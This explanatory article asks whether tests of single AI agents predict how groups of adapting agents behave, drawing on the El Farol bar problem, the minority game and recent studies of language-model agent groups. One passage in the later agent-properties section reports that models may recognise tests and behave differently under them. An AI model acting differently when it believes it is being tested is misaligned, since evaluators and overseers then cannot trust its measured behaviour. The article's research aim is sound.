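# Can tests of single AI agents predict how agents behave together when they adapt to one another?

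## What a test of one agent measures, and what changes when other agents adapt

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions over many steps, such as searching, buying, booking, or writing and running code. Developers mostly test agents one at a time, giving each a task and scoring the result. In use, an agent often shares a road, a market, a network or a pool of computing power with other agents, which may change their behavior in response to what it does. A group can then behave badly even though every member passed its test. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about a group by testing its members individually.

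A crawler that collects training data for language models would do well in any test of one crawler if it fetched pages quickly. But several such crawlers, competing to download from small code-hosting websites, took some of those sites down with traffic that resembled a deliberate attack (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*).

### Scores and response rules

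A single-agent evaluation tests one agent alone, or against an environment or record that does not respond to it. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) is an example. It replayed the news of January to March 2026, day by day, to agents whose underlying models had learned nothing later than 2025, and asked them to forecast the answers to 330 questions about those months. The best agent's top answer was right on 25% of the questions. An agent's forecasts cannot change the news, and Goel and colleagues chose forecasting partly for that reason, since they could use events that really happened without having to guess how the world would have reacted to the agent. They acknowledge that the method does not suit decisions in which the agent's action, or the forecast itself, alters the outcome.

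A test of one agent usually yields a score. That score depends on the agent's response rule, which maps the history the agent has seen to the action it takes. For most language-model agents, nobody can write this rule down, so a tester can only sample it by showing the agent a history and watching what it does. Willis and colleagues avoided this problem by having language models write their strategies as short programs. In their games, each player chooses to cooperate or defect, and after each round learns only how many players cooperated. A simple rule might cooperate in the first round, and afterwards whenever at least one other player cooperated in the previous round. Over seven rounds with four players, the other three can produce 5,461 different histories, few enough for Willis and colleagues to run every program on all of them and see everything it would do in that game. An agent that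 reads web pages and email faces far too many histories to be tested this way.

### A rule that works on the record and fails in the crowd

In a simplified form of the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem, 100 people decide each week whether to go to a bar that is pleasant when at most 60 come. Attendance is an aggregate outcome, a total that everyone's choices produce together and everyone tries to forecast. A week with more than 60 guests is an overload. The capacity ratio, capacity C divided by the number of agents N, is 0.6.

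Someone tests the rule "go if last week's attendance was 60 or less" on a record of 100 weeks. Attendance in the record alternates between ten quiet weeks, with 45 guests a week, and ten crowded weeks, with 75. The rule makes 99 choices, starting in the second week, and is wrong only in the nine weeks when attendance changes, so it is right 91% of the time.

Now all 100 people adopt the rule. After a quiet week everybody goes, and the bar overflows. The next week everybody remembers the crowd and stays at home, so the bar is empty, and the week after that everybody goes again. Attendance alternates between 100 and 0, and the rule is wrong every week. The test contained no mistake, but the long spells in its record came from how people behaved before they all adopted the rule.

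This rule would have worked for a single newcomer among people who kept their old habits. One extra guest changes the verdict on a week only if exactly 60 others turn up, so a replay is nearly accurate for one new agent among many unchanged ones.

When many copies of the rule are deployed at once, whether it stays right depends on how many there are. Suppose that 45 other people come every week during a quiet spell. Fifteen copies fill the bar to exactly 60, and the rule stays right. A sixteenth brings attendance to 61, so the following week all sixteen stay away and only 45 people come. The week after that, all sixteen return and attendance is 61 again. The copies are now wrong every week. The replay gives the same 91% whether there are fifteen copies or sixteen.

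Outcomes are even less predictable when many different agents all keep learning. Some of the 100 people may notice the alternation and reverse the rule, going after a crowded week and staying at home after a quiet one. As long as fewer than 40 people do this, they are right every week and everyone else is wrong, which gives the others a reason to join them. Once their number reaches 40, the 60 people who kept the old rule fill the bar exactly every week, and the 40 are right to stay at home because one more guest would overload it. The old rule, which scored 91% on the record and zero among its own copies, now scores 100%. Real learners may not reach such a stable state. Their behaviour may instead cycle or wander without settling, which is called non-equilibrium dynamics.

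Financial firms have long faced this problem because they test most trading strategies on historical prices. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) compared that method, called market replay, with a simulated market whose traders react. In the replay, one experimental trader placed a single large order into a stream of recorded orders. The price jumped, further for larger orders, then drifted back towards its recorded path because the recorded orders stayed the same. In the simulation, 100 simple automated traders chose at random whether to buy or sell, but based their prices on the market and their own holdings. Balch and colleagues ran each trial twice with the same random numbers, with and without the large order. After the large order, the simulated price settled at a new level.

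They do not conclude that simulation is the better method. The simulated traders were crude, and nobody can rerun a real market without the order to learn which result is closer to the truth. The two experiments also sized their orders differently, so we cannot compare them to estimate how far a replay errs. The comparison does show how a replay can err, because recorded traders cannot react to the order, and traders who can react may keep the price from returning to its earlier level.

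### Best responses, equilibria and three kinds of adaptation

In game theory, a co-player is another agent whose actions affect the outcome for the agent under study. A best response is the strategy that gives an agent the best outcome, given what its co-players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests five language models in a game that illustrates these terms. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool reaches 120, players keep whatever they have not contributed. Otherwise, they all lose everything with probability p. Suppose five players contribute 2 in every round, for a total of 100. The sixth can contribute 20 and keep 20 for certain,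 or contribute nothing and keep 40 with probability 1 − p, which is worth 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing 20 is the best response when p is above one half. If the other five contribute nothing, the sixth cannot bring the pool to 120 even with all 40 units, so for any p below 1 its best response is to contribute nothing too.

So at a risk of 0.9, the game has an equilibrium in which everyone pays 20 and keeps 20, and another in which nobody pays and everyone keeps 4 on average. Even an analyst who knew that all six agents play best responses would not know which to expect.

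Testers often fill all the seats with copies of one model, a narrow kind of group test known as self-play. When six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played together, almost every copy contributed 2 in every round at every level of risk, including zero, where there was nothing to protect. The group reached its target in every game, so a tester who ran self-play only at one high level of risk could not tell this fixed habit from good judgement. The habit also left no margin to cover a player who contributed less. When Huynh and colleagues gave one of the six seats to Qwen3-235B, a model that usually contributed nothing in the last round, the group reached its target in only 11 of 30 games.

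Agents can also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. For example, an agent might go to the bar with probability 0.6 every week, whatever happened before. In the capacity-matching baseline, every agent independently requests the shared resource with probability C/N. This baseline is useful for comparison because its agents don't forecast.

An agent adapts when it changes how it acts because of what it has observed of earlier outcomes or other agents. This happens in three ways, on different timescales.

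Within a single conversation or game, the agent's actions change while its response rule stays the same. The programs in Willis and colleagues' games adapt in this sense, because they respond differently to each new history even though nobody edits them during play. Single-agent tests can capture some of this adaptation if they include a wide enough range of histories.

Retraining changes the rule itself. A developer trains a new version of the agent on data from use or from a simulator, and the old test results no longer describe the agent. Training on a fixed record can also build the record's flaw into the new version. Balch and colleagues warn that a trading strategy that learns from market replay may come to exploit price patterns that would not exist in a market that reacted to its trades.

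Users can also switch to agents that do better, which changes the mix of agents without changing any individual agent. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each of whom picked a model and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users compared their earnings with those of a randomly chosen other user and tended to copy the higher earner's choices. When the agents played in groups of 64, selfish instructions came to dominate in all three games, and joint welfare ended between 4% and 23% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and Willis and colleagues treat it as a sign of the direction of selection pressure, not as a forecast of any real market. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the agents do not know the rules of their market, so selection works on them without any of them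 planning for it.

### What there is to predict

Joint behaviour is what a group of agents does together, measured on the group rather than on its members. A prediction of joint behaviour has to specify whether it concerns the average outcome, its variability, the worst case, or who gains and who loses. Three groups of 100 people at the same bar show how much these measures can diverge.

| | All 100 follow the rule | 60 follow it, 40 do the reverse | All go with probability 0.6 |
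|---|---|---|---|
| Average attendance | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 50 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Weeks with an overload | 50% | none | 46% |
| Highest attendance | 100 | 60 | about 71 in a typical year |
| Choices that turn out right | none | all | about half |
| Who gains | nobody | the same 60 people every week | everyone at times, by chance |

The group with an average attendance of 50 gets every evening wrong, even though the bar holds 60. It overloads the bar about as often as the people who go at random, but by 40 guests rather than about four. Attendance in the mixed group looks ideal, but 40 of its people never go.

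Goel and colleagues found a milder version of the same split when they ran three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 together in FutureSim and let each see the group's combined forecast. The copies performed about as well as copies running alone. But their forecasts moved closer together over time, even though the scoring rule rewarded forecasts that differed from the crowd's, whereas the forecasts of separate copies had drifted apart. In this one small experiment with one model, the single-agent test predicted average performance but not the spread of the forecasts.

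The choice of single-agent measurement matters as much. The tester may have scored a record of the agent's behavior, sampled its response rule, or measured a general trait. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists candidate traits, including how heavily an agent discounts future rewards, whether it can predict how others will respond, and how easily others can exploit it. A test of one agent may be unable to measure some traits. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* distinguishes properties that an observer can see in an isolated agent from those that appear only in relation to other agents.

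The question is then how closely we can predict a named joint quantity, measured on the group itself, from stated measurements of single agents and the make-up of the group. In the bar example, the replay score suggests that 91% of choices will be right, but among 100 copies none are, so the error is 91 percentage points. By contrast, anyone who knows the response rule, and knows that all 100 people follow it, can work out the whole alternating series exactly. Predictions for real agents will be less precise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that repeated runs from exactly the same state can end differently, so part of the error is due to chance, and measuring the agents better will not remove it.

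Researchers' answers fall into three broad views. The first is that joint behaviour can be predicted from the properties of individual agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes to measure these properties one by one and learn how each affects the outcome of interactions. The second is that agents should be evaluated together. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, would score the full record of all the agents' actions and messages, because some failures may not show in any one agent. On the strictest form of this view, only a test of the assembled system is enough. The third view is that the shared situation matters more than the agents in it. Balch and colleagues cite Gode and Sunder's 1993 finding that a market's efficiency can come from its structure even when the traders bid at random. Tewolde, in *A Science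 of Cooperation Infrastructure*, asks which infrastructure choices lead AI agents to outcomes that benefit them all.

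## The El Farol bar problem and the minority game

People seldom keep following a rule that keeps failing, so in the original version of the bar problem, named after the El Farol bar in Santa Fe, each person has several forecasting rules and switches between them. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) argued against economists' usual assumption that people deduce the best action from known facts. He thought that in complicated situations people look for patterns, act on whichever guess has worked best lately, and drop it once it stops working.

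### Arthur's model step by step

The 100 people decide without talking to one another, and they know only how many people came in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 people to come and stays at home if they expect more than 60. Arthur leaves the case of exactly 60 open. The simplified version counts it as a pleasant evening, which changes little.

A predictor is a function that forecasts next week's attendance from recent attendance figures. Arthur's examples include "the same as last week", "the same as five weeks ago" and a constant 67. Each person has their own fixed set of predictors, tracks how accurate each one has been, and acts on the currently most accurate one, which Arthur calls the active predictor.

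Suppose weekly attendance was 34, 45, 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, figures taken from Arthur's sample. One person has three predictors and judges each by its average error over the last two weeks.

| Predictor | Forecast for week 6 (actual 22) | Forecast for week 7 (actual 35) | Average error | Forecast for week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 56 | 22 | 23.5 | 35 |
| Same as two weeks ago | 40 | 56 | 19.5 | 22 |
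| Same as five weeks ago | 34 | 45 | 11 | 76 |

The five-week predictor has the smallest error, so she follows it and stays home in week 8, although her other two predictors forecast a quiet evening. If only 30 people come that week, the five-week predictor is wrong by 46. "Same as last week" then has the best two-week record, so she follows it and goes in week 9.

The real program uses a longer memory. Zambrano (2004), in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, worked from Arthur's original code and gives the score as

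new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × |forecast − attendance|,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly old errors fade. A low score means an accurate predictor.

Attendance in the first weeks and everyone's predictors together determine attendance in every later week, but Arthur saw no easy way to compute it except by running the simulation.

### Why a shared forecast defeats itself

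When all 100 people followed one rule, the bar was alternately full and empty. A forecast can fail in the same way even when some people do not share it. With room for 60, a forecast of a quiet evening is certain to fail if 61 people come because of it, whatever the other 39 do. A forecast of an overload is certain to fail if 40 people stay home because of it, since at most 60 can then come. People who drop failed predictors are therefore pushed towards forecasts that differ from their neighbours'. *The El Farol Bar Problem*, a later summary by Arthur, compares these self-defeating forecasts to the Liar's Paradox.

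Arthur concluded that no forecasting model could be correct if everyone used it. Zambrano disagrees, pointing out that although a shared forecast of a definite number fails, people can share a correct forecast if it is stated in probabilities. If each person attends with a probability of about 0.6, they can all correctly expect attendance of around 60, with roughly even odds of overcrowding, and nobody has much reason to change what they do.

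### What the simulation found

Arthur wrote several dozen predictors, made many copies of each, and gave each person a random set of, for example, 6, 12 or 23. Regular cycles soon disappeared, because people who noticed that the bar filled every third week stayed home that week. Average attendance always converged to 60. On average, 40% of the active predictors forecast more than 60 guests and 60% forecast fewer, but the predictors in each group kept changing.

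Arthur explains this as the result of feedback. If 70% of the active predictors kept forecasting a crowd, only about 30 people would come. Predictors that forecast around 30 would then look accurate, so more people would act on them and attendance would rise. Arthur admitted that he could not easily make this argument exact.

The feedback requires some variety in the predictors people hold. If every predictor forecast fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week. Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if everyone held the same set of predictors. Everyone would then give each predictor the same score and act on the same one, so attendance would be 0 or 100 every week. Researchers have since had language models play this game to see whether copies of one model behave like that.

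### An easy average and a difficult spread

Zambrano explained the average of 60 by rewriting the problem as a prediction game. Each player guesses how many other players will guess below 60, naming a number from 0 to 100, and loses more points the further off the guess is. All of this game's equilibria are in mixed strategies, meaning that at least some players choose their number at random. In every one, the median attendance is exactly 60 and the mean is within one of 60. Zambrano also showed that the people in Arthur's model act as if they were choosing their best prediction each week based on past weeks, with older weeks counting for less.

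Zambrano then ran Arthur's code for 10,000 weeks. Median attendance was 60 and the mean was 59.07, as the equilibria require. He also claims that the whole distribution of attendance converges to the set of equilibria, but this is hard to reconcile with the standard deviation of 12.8 in his run. In an equilibrium people randomise independently, so with average attendance near 60 the standard deviation cannot exceed about 4.9.

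Busy weeks also tended to follow quiet ones, so their order was not random. Attendance crossed its median 7,901 times, compared with about 5,000 for a random sequence. A single newcomer who went after busy weeks and stayed home after quiet ones would have been right roughly 79% of the time. Zambrano warns that his result does not mean people had learned to predict one another or had adopted mixed strategies.

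*Shedding light on El Farol*, by Challet, Marsili and Ottino, argues that attendance can average about 60 without anyone learning. Suppose each person draws predictors at random from all possible functions of past attendance. Each prediction is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so each person goes to the bar about 60% of the time, and with 100 people the average is close to 60. The paper argues that the hard question is whether people can reduce the fluctuations around 60, because both empty places and excess guests are waste.

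Their argument applies to people whose strategies already send them to the bar about as often as there is room. When strategies sent people too often or too rarely, adaptation helped bring average attendance closer to capacity. In simulations with 60 places, short memories and strategies that prescribed going half the time, average attendance stayed close to 60 over a range of group sizes around 120. Without adaptation, it would have matched capacity only at 120 itself. But near 120, more of the group was dissatisfied when people adapted than when they chose at random.

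The capacity-matching baseline makes the comparison with random choice precise. Its number of requests, A, follows a binomial distribution:

P(A = k) = [N! / (k!(N − k)!)] × (C/N)^k × (1 − C/N)^(N − k).

Summing this from k = C + 1 to N gives the probability of an overload. Attendance has mean C and variance C(1 − C/N). With 100 agents and 60 places, the standard deviation is 4.9, about 8% of capacity. With 10,000 agents and 6,000 places, it is 49, less than 1% of capacity.

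Mean attendance is much easier to predict than its spread because it depends only on how often each agent goes. If agent i goes with probability p_i, mean attendance is the sum of the p_i, whether or not the agents' choices are correlated. The variance is the sum of the p_i(1 − p_i) plus a covariance for every ordered pair of agents, and 100 agents form 9,900 ordered pairs. If everyone goes 60% of the time and any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, the variance is 24 × (1 + 99ρ). A correlation of only 0.06 raises the standard deviation from 4.9 to about 12.8, the figure in Zambrano's run. A tester can estimate how often an agent goes by watching that agent alone, but to estimate the correlation, the tester must also know how the other agents respond to the same history.

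Challet and colleagues also changed how people score their predictors. They reward a predictor for leading to the right decision, whereas Arthur's program rewards accuracy, because a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision. If 59 people come, a forecast of 61 is off by only two but wrongly keeps a person at home, while a forecast of 5 is off by 54 but correctly sends them to the bar. For the same reason, a single-agent evaluation that scores forecasts by their error can rank agents that make worse decisions above agents that make better ones.

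### More computation, worse use of the bar

Arthur guessed that cleverer forecasters would not change his results in any important way. Rand and Stonedahl tested this in *The El Farol Bar Problem and Computational Effort* by letting each agent improve its predictors between visits. Each agent had ten predictors, each a weighted sum of the last ten weeks' attendance. Every week, a genetic algorithm recombined and occasionally mutated the more accurate predictors for 0 to 20 generations, depending on the setting. They ran each setting 30 times for 500 weeks and measured the last 100 weeks.

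Mean attendance was 57.69 with no evolution and 56.52 with ten generations a week. The second figure is close to the 56.32 that Fogel and colleagues found in 1999 with a similar method. Rand and Stonedahl also measured the number of satisfied guests, counting everyone present if the bar was not too full and nobody if it was. As computation increased, that number fell and attendance fluctuated more.

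They suspect that more computation makes the agents' predictors more alike, because all the agents fit the same short record. They did not measure how alike the predictors were, and they call the results tentative.

Their count of satisfied guests also casts doubt on their starting point. They assume that people who toss a coin use the bar poorly, because only 50 come on average. But by the binomial formula, coin-tossers overload the bar in fewer than 2% of weeks and average about 49 satisfied guests a week. People who go with probability 0.6 average only about 30, because they overload the bar in 46% of weeks. Since one guest too many spoils the evening for everyone, more guests are satisfied when average attendance is far enough below capacity to leave room for fluctuations.

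### The minority game

Physicists needed a simpler model to study the fluctuations. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, Challet and Zhang replaced the bar with two equivalent sides. In each round of their minority game, an odd number N of agents each choose a side, and those on the less crowded side win a point. All agents then learn which side won, but not by how much.

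Each agent remembers the last m winning sides, so it can face 2^m different histories. A strategy is a table that lists one choice for every history. There are 2^(2^m) such tables, or 16 for m = 2, 256 for m = 3 and 65,536 for m = 4. Before the game, each agent receives S strategies at random, which it keeps throughout. After every round, it gives a virtual point to each of its strategies that would have picked the winning side, including those it did not use. It then plays the strategy with the most virtual points and breaks ties by tossing a coin.

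In symbols, agent i's choice a_i is +1 for one side and −1 for the other, and A is the sum of all the choices. The virtual score of the agent's strategy s changes by

U_i,s(t + 1) = U_i,s(t) − a_i,s(t) × sign A(t),

where a_i,s is the choice that strategy s prescribes for the current history. This version subtracts a point for a wrong choice, which leaves the ranking of the strategies unchanged.

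The two sides are interchangeable, so A averages zero over time, as *Minority Games* (2008) notes. The number of winners in a round is (N − |A|)/2, so large swings in A mean few winners. The usual measure of waste is the variance σ², the average of A². Random choice gives σ² = N, so the group does worse than agents that toss coins when σ²/N is above 1 and better when it is below 1.

### How memory and group size set the variance

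In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated groups of 11 to 1,001 agents with two strategies each. They found that σ²/N depends almost entirely on 2^m/N, the number of possible histories divided by the number of agents. With 101 agents, the pattern was as follows:

| Memory m | 2^m/N | Variance compared with random choice | Do the last m results help to predict the next winner? |
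|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | much larger | no |
| 5 | 0.32 | smaller | no |
| 6 | 0.63 | smallest | yes |
| 10 | 10.1 | smaller, rising towards random | yes |

Below a critical value of 2^m/N, the agents' competition removes every pattern that their own strategies could use, and no agent wins more than half the time. Above it, some patterns remain, and some agents win more than half the time.

Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, calculated the critical value for infinitely many agents as 0.3374. In Savit and colleagues' finite groups, the variance was lowest at a value closer to 0.5. *Self-organization, resources and strategies in a minority game* reports that the variance equals that of random choice at about 0.2. Between 0.2 and the critical point, then, the group still does better than random choice, although summaries of the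 game often describe everything below the critical point as worse than random.

Savit and colleagues explain the waste at low values by following a single history through the game. The first time it appears, no strategy has yet scored on it, and the agents split almost evenly. If side 1 wins, every strategy that prescribes side 1 for this history gains a point. When the history returns, an agent chooses side 0 only if both its strategies prescribe side 0, which happens one time in four. So about 75% of the agents choose side 1 and lose. The strategies that prescribe side 0 then gain a point, which levels the scores, and the agents split almost evenly again the third time the history appears.

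If each player has S strategies, the same reasoning puts a share of 1 − 2^(−S) of players on the losing side, or 87.5% for three strategies. This fits Challet and Zhang's finding that when they gave 1,001 players between two and nine strategies, players with more strategies generally did worse.

As the number of possible histories per agent grows, the agents' strategies overlap less and the crowds shrink. Moro's *The Minority Game* describes behavior near the critical point in terms of crowds and anti-crowds. One group of agents follows one strategy, another follows its exact opposite, and their choices largely cancel out. When memories are very long, the agents' choices are almost unrelated and the variance approaches that of coin-tossing.

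Agents do not need the true history to coordinate this way. Moro reports that when Cavagna replaced it with random strings, showing every agent the same string, the variance hardly changed. The size of the swings depends on all agents reacting to the same signal, whether or not it is true. This result does not carry over fully to the bar problem. Challet, Marsili and Ottino found that true and random histories could lead to clearly different attendance there when strategies prescribed going too often or too seldom for the space available.

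A test of a single agent can measure its memory, but not whether that memory is good for the group. For eleven agents that remember three rounds, the ratio of possible histories to agents is 0.73, and groups at that ratio do better than random choice. For 1,001 agents with the same memory, the ratio is 0.008, far into the range where groups do worse than random choice. Longer memory can also help an individual, but that doesn't show how a group would do if every agent had the same memory. When Challet and Zhang mixed players with memories of one to ten rounds, those with longer memories won more often, though the advantage levelled off at about six rounds.

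The strategies are even harder to rank. Challet and Zhang found that the average virtual scores of all the strategies converged over long games. Players who did badly had used their strategies at the wrong moments or held an unlucky combination. When Challet and Zhang repeatedly replaced the worst player with an exact copy of the best, the population filled with copies and the waste became enormous. When they let one strategy change with each copy, the fluctuations shrank instead.

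A small change in the individual rule can also greatly change the group's behavior. Agents in the minority game score their unused strategies as if their own choice had no effect on the total. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina corrected this, so that each agent counted what it would actually have won by using them. The correction is of order 1/√N relative to the total, or about 1% for 10,000 agents, but it led the group to settle into a Nash equilibrium with far less waste. Replaying recorded rounds would not reveal this effect.

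### Four agents who all play best responses

Equilibrium agents do better in the minority game, but the game can have very different equilibria, as the six-player contribution game does. An example small enough to check by hand has four people and a bar with two places. Each person receives +1 for going when at most two people go, or for staying home when more than two go, and −1 otherwise.

| People who go | Payoff for going | Payoff for staying | Can anyone gain by switching alone? |
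|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −1 | yes, by going |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | yes, by going |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | no |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | no |
| 4 | −1 | – | yes, by staying |

When two people go, a third who joined them would overload the bar and get −1, the same as for staying home. When three go, any of them who stayed home instead would leave the bar uncrowded and still get −1. Both situations are therefore Nash equilibria, though weak ones, since some people could switch without losing anything. Depending on which equilibrium people repeat each week, the bar is either always or never overloaded.

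There is also an equilibrium in which all four go with the same probability p. One person is willing to randomise only if going and staying pay equally well. Going pays +1 if at most one of the other three goes, and staying pays +1 if all three go. The two probabilities must match:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³.

Expanding the left side gives 1 − 3p² + 2p³, so the condition becomes p³ − 3p² + 1 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.653. The bar is overloaded when three or four people go, which has probability 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or about 56.8%.

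The capacity-matching baseline has p = 1/2 and overloads the bar with probability 4/16 + 1/16 = 31.25%. Its average payoff is also better, at −0.375 against about −0.444 in the mixed equilibrium. But it is not an equilibrium, because when the other three toss coins, the average payoff is 0 for going and −0.75 for staying home, so each person would rather go every time. With 100 people and 60 places, the overload rates are much closer. The symmetric equilibrium has p ≈ 0.606 and an overload in about 51% of weeks, against 46% for the baseline.

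The four-person game also has equilibria in which two people always go and one always stays at home. The fourth person gets −1 either way, so any probability of going is a best response, and none of the other three can gain by switching, whatever that probability is. The bar is overloaded exactly when the fourth person goes. So even if tests had established that all four people always play a best response to one another, the overload rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

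## The view that single-agent tests can predict joint behaviour

Nobody could determine the overload rate in the four-person bar because "plays a best response" doesn't specify what a person does when two choices are equally good. A complete response rule would specify this. Anyone who had all four rules and the attendance so far could work out who will go next week, add the result to the history and repeat. If a rule involves chance, the same procedure gives probabilities. The main argument for predicting joint behaviour from tests of single agents is that such rules are enough, because a group does only what its members do and each member does what its rule prescribes for the history it has seen.

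Retraining can change the rules, so the forecaster must also know the retraining procedure and include each retraining as a step in the calculation. Often the forecaster can do this calculation only by running a simulation, as with Arthur's model, though Zambrano derived that model's average attendance of 60 from theory.

### Computing a group from probes of one agent

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) did such a calculation for language models in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In their game, two randomly chosen agents each name one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. An agent remembers both words from each of its last five meetings. Each meeting has four possible results, so an agent with zero to five meetings in memory can be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 memory states.

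Flint and colleagues described each state to a single model and recorded how likely it was to choose each word. They then simulated whole populations by looking up these probabilities, which avoids the 20,000 model calls that one round of live play would take with 10,000 agents. They report that the simulations closely matched the models' actual choices.

For very large populations, an equation replaces the simulation. If x_k is the share of agents in memory state k, then

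dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. These probabilities all follow from the probes of one model, and the equation shows which word a large population can settle on.

A smaller test that covered only each model's first choice, made with an empty memory, would have been misleading. Llama 3.1 at first leaned towards "straight" over "gay", yet groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". When the words were "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same starting preference, but groups of Qwen or Phi settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama on "his". The models differed in how they responded to the histories that built up later, which the smaller test would not measure.

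Sometimes two numbers can stand in for the whole rule. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of agents that each support one of two opposed opinions, such as globalism and nationalism. One agent at a time sees a list of everyone else's opinions and states its own, with no memory of earlier rounds. If m is the share supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, the probability that an agent chooses A is close to

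P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards A. The group can stop changing when the agents' responses to the average m reproduce that average, which means m = tanh[β(m + h)].

Take β = 2 and h = 0.1. An agent that sees an even split chooses A about 60% of the time. But the equation has a stable solution at m ≈ −0.93, so a group that starts out mostly supporting B can stay there for a very long time, with about 97% of agents backing the opinion they would not have chosen by themselves. This can happen only if β is above 1 and h is smaller in size than

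√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

which is about 0.27 when β = 2. At h = 0.3, the same group would drift back to A.

De Marzo and colleagues tested this limit on nine models with 20 opinion pairs each, starting every group with 95% of its agents on the side they disfavoured. The formula correctly separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that returned to the side they favoured. Of all 100 opinion pairs, more than 60% fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B and about 30% did for GPT-5 mini. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of physicists' models of how opinions spread, also describes these models as a promising way to predict what groups of AI agents will do.

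De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning individual agents does not guarantee anything about the group. This is compatible with the case for single-agent tests, because the two claims concern different tests. Asking an agent for its opinion without showing it other agents' opinions does not reveal how it responds to a majority, but showing it invented lists of those opinions does. The results form a curve of how the agent's response varies with the opinions it sees, which can be used to predict the group's behaviour. The prediction also requires knowing the group's initial opinions, since groups of identical agents ended on opposite sides depending on where they started.

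*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a similar point formally by constructing pairs of agents that are safe on every input when each runs alone but unsafe when they run together. Finding that an agent is safe alone doesn't establish how it responds to messages that only a partner would send. An analyst who knows both agents' rules can treat the pair as one larger agent, as the paper suggests, but then faces all the difficulties of verifying a single agent again.

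General ability scores are even less informative about the rule. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, tested 41 Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, coding and science, and on 198 questions drawn from four coordination games. Models with higher general scores tended to coordinate better, but models with similar general scores often differed widely. Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters improved from 23% to 64% on the general tests between the first and third generations. On the coordination questions, models of that size stayed between 20% and 35% from the first generation to Qwen2.5. Each model answered the written questions alone, so the study shows that general scores are a poor guide to answers about coordination, but not whether better-chosen questions could predict live play.

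### Why test agents one at a time

Hu and colleagues point out that an interactive test takes many steps and repeated trials, while a model answers a question in a single pass. The number of possible groups also grows quickly as models are added. Ten models can fill the six seats of the contribution game in 5,005 different combinations, but testing them one at a time requires only ten sets of tests. Single-agent tests are also easier to vary, because a tester can change one detail of a history and ask again. In a live group, the other agents would react to the change and alter the rest of the history.

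The Cooperative AI Foundation's proposal, written by Cecilia Elena Tilli, adds that models may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Famous games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma probably appear in their training data, and a simulated dilemma looks unlike most of the work agents do today. In at least some cases, a task that measures a single property can look more like ordinary work.

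Tilli has other objections to running more of these games. Results from simple games generalise poorly to complicated settings, and in complicated games it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Rewording a game can change what a model does, even if the game's structure stays the same. Current agents may also cooperate only because they are bad at pursuing their own goals, which would give false reassurance about more capable agents.

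### The agent-properties proposal

The foundation would instead measure each agent property and study how it affects interactions. Its list of properties came from a 2025 workshop and has five clusters. The proposal does not link each cluster to a particular outcome, but its questions about agents suggest what each cluster could help predict.

| Cluster | Some of its properties | What it could help to predict |
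|---|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | altruism, spite, discounting of future rewards | whether agents give up gains now to preserve a shared resource |
| Modelling itself and others | working out what others want and will do, assumptions about strangers | how well agents anticipate one another |
| Communication and commitments | credibility, keeping promises, threats, deception | whether agents reach agreements and keep them |
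| Normative intelligence and behaviour | recognising norms, following them, punishing violators | whether a norm survives when someone breaks it |
| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | consistency, finding equilibria, judging coalitions, exploitability | which equilibrium agents reach and who gains from it |

*Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, the workshop paper that followed in 2026, qualifies this view by including properties that appear only in interaction alongside those visible in isolation. A tester could estimate how an agent discounts the future by offering it a choice between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. But how easily others can exploit an agent depends on who they are, so measuring that requires a co-player and is no longer a single-agent test. Tilli also warns that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another, and that omitting or misdefining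 a key property could undermine earlier analysis. She would therefore still simulate whole groups to check predictions made from properties.

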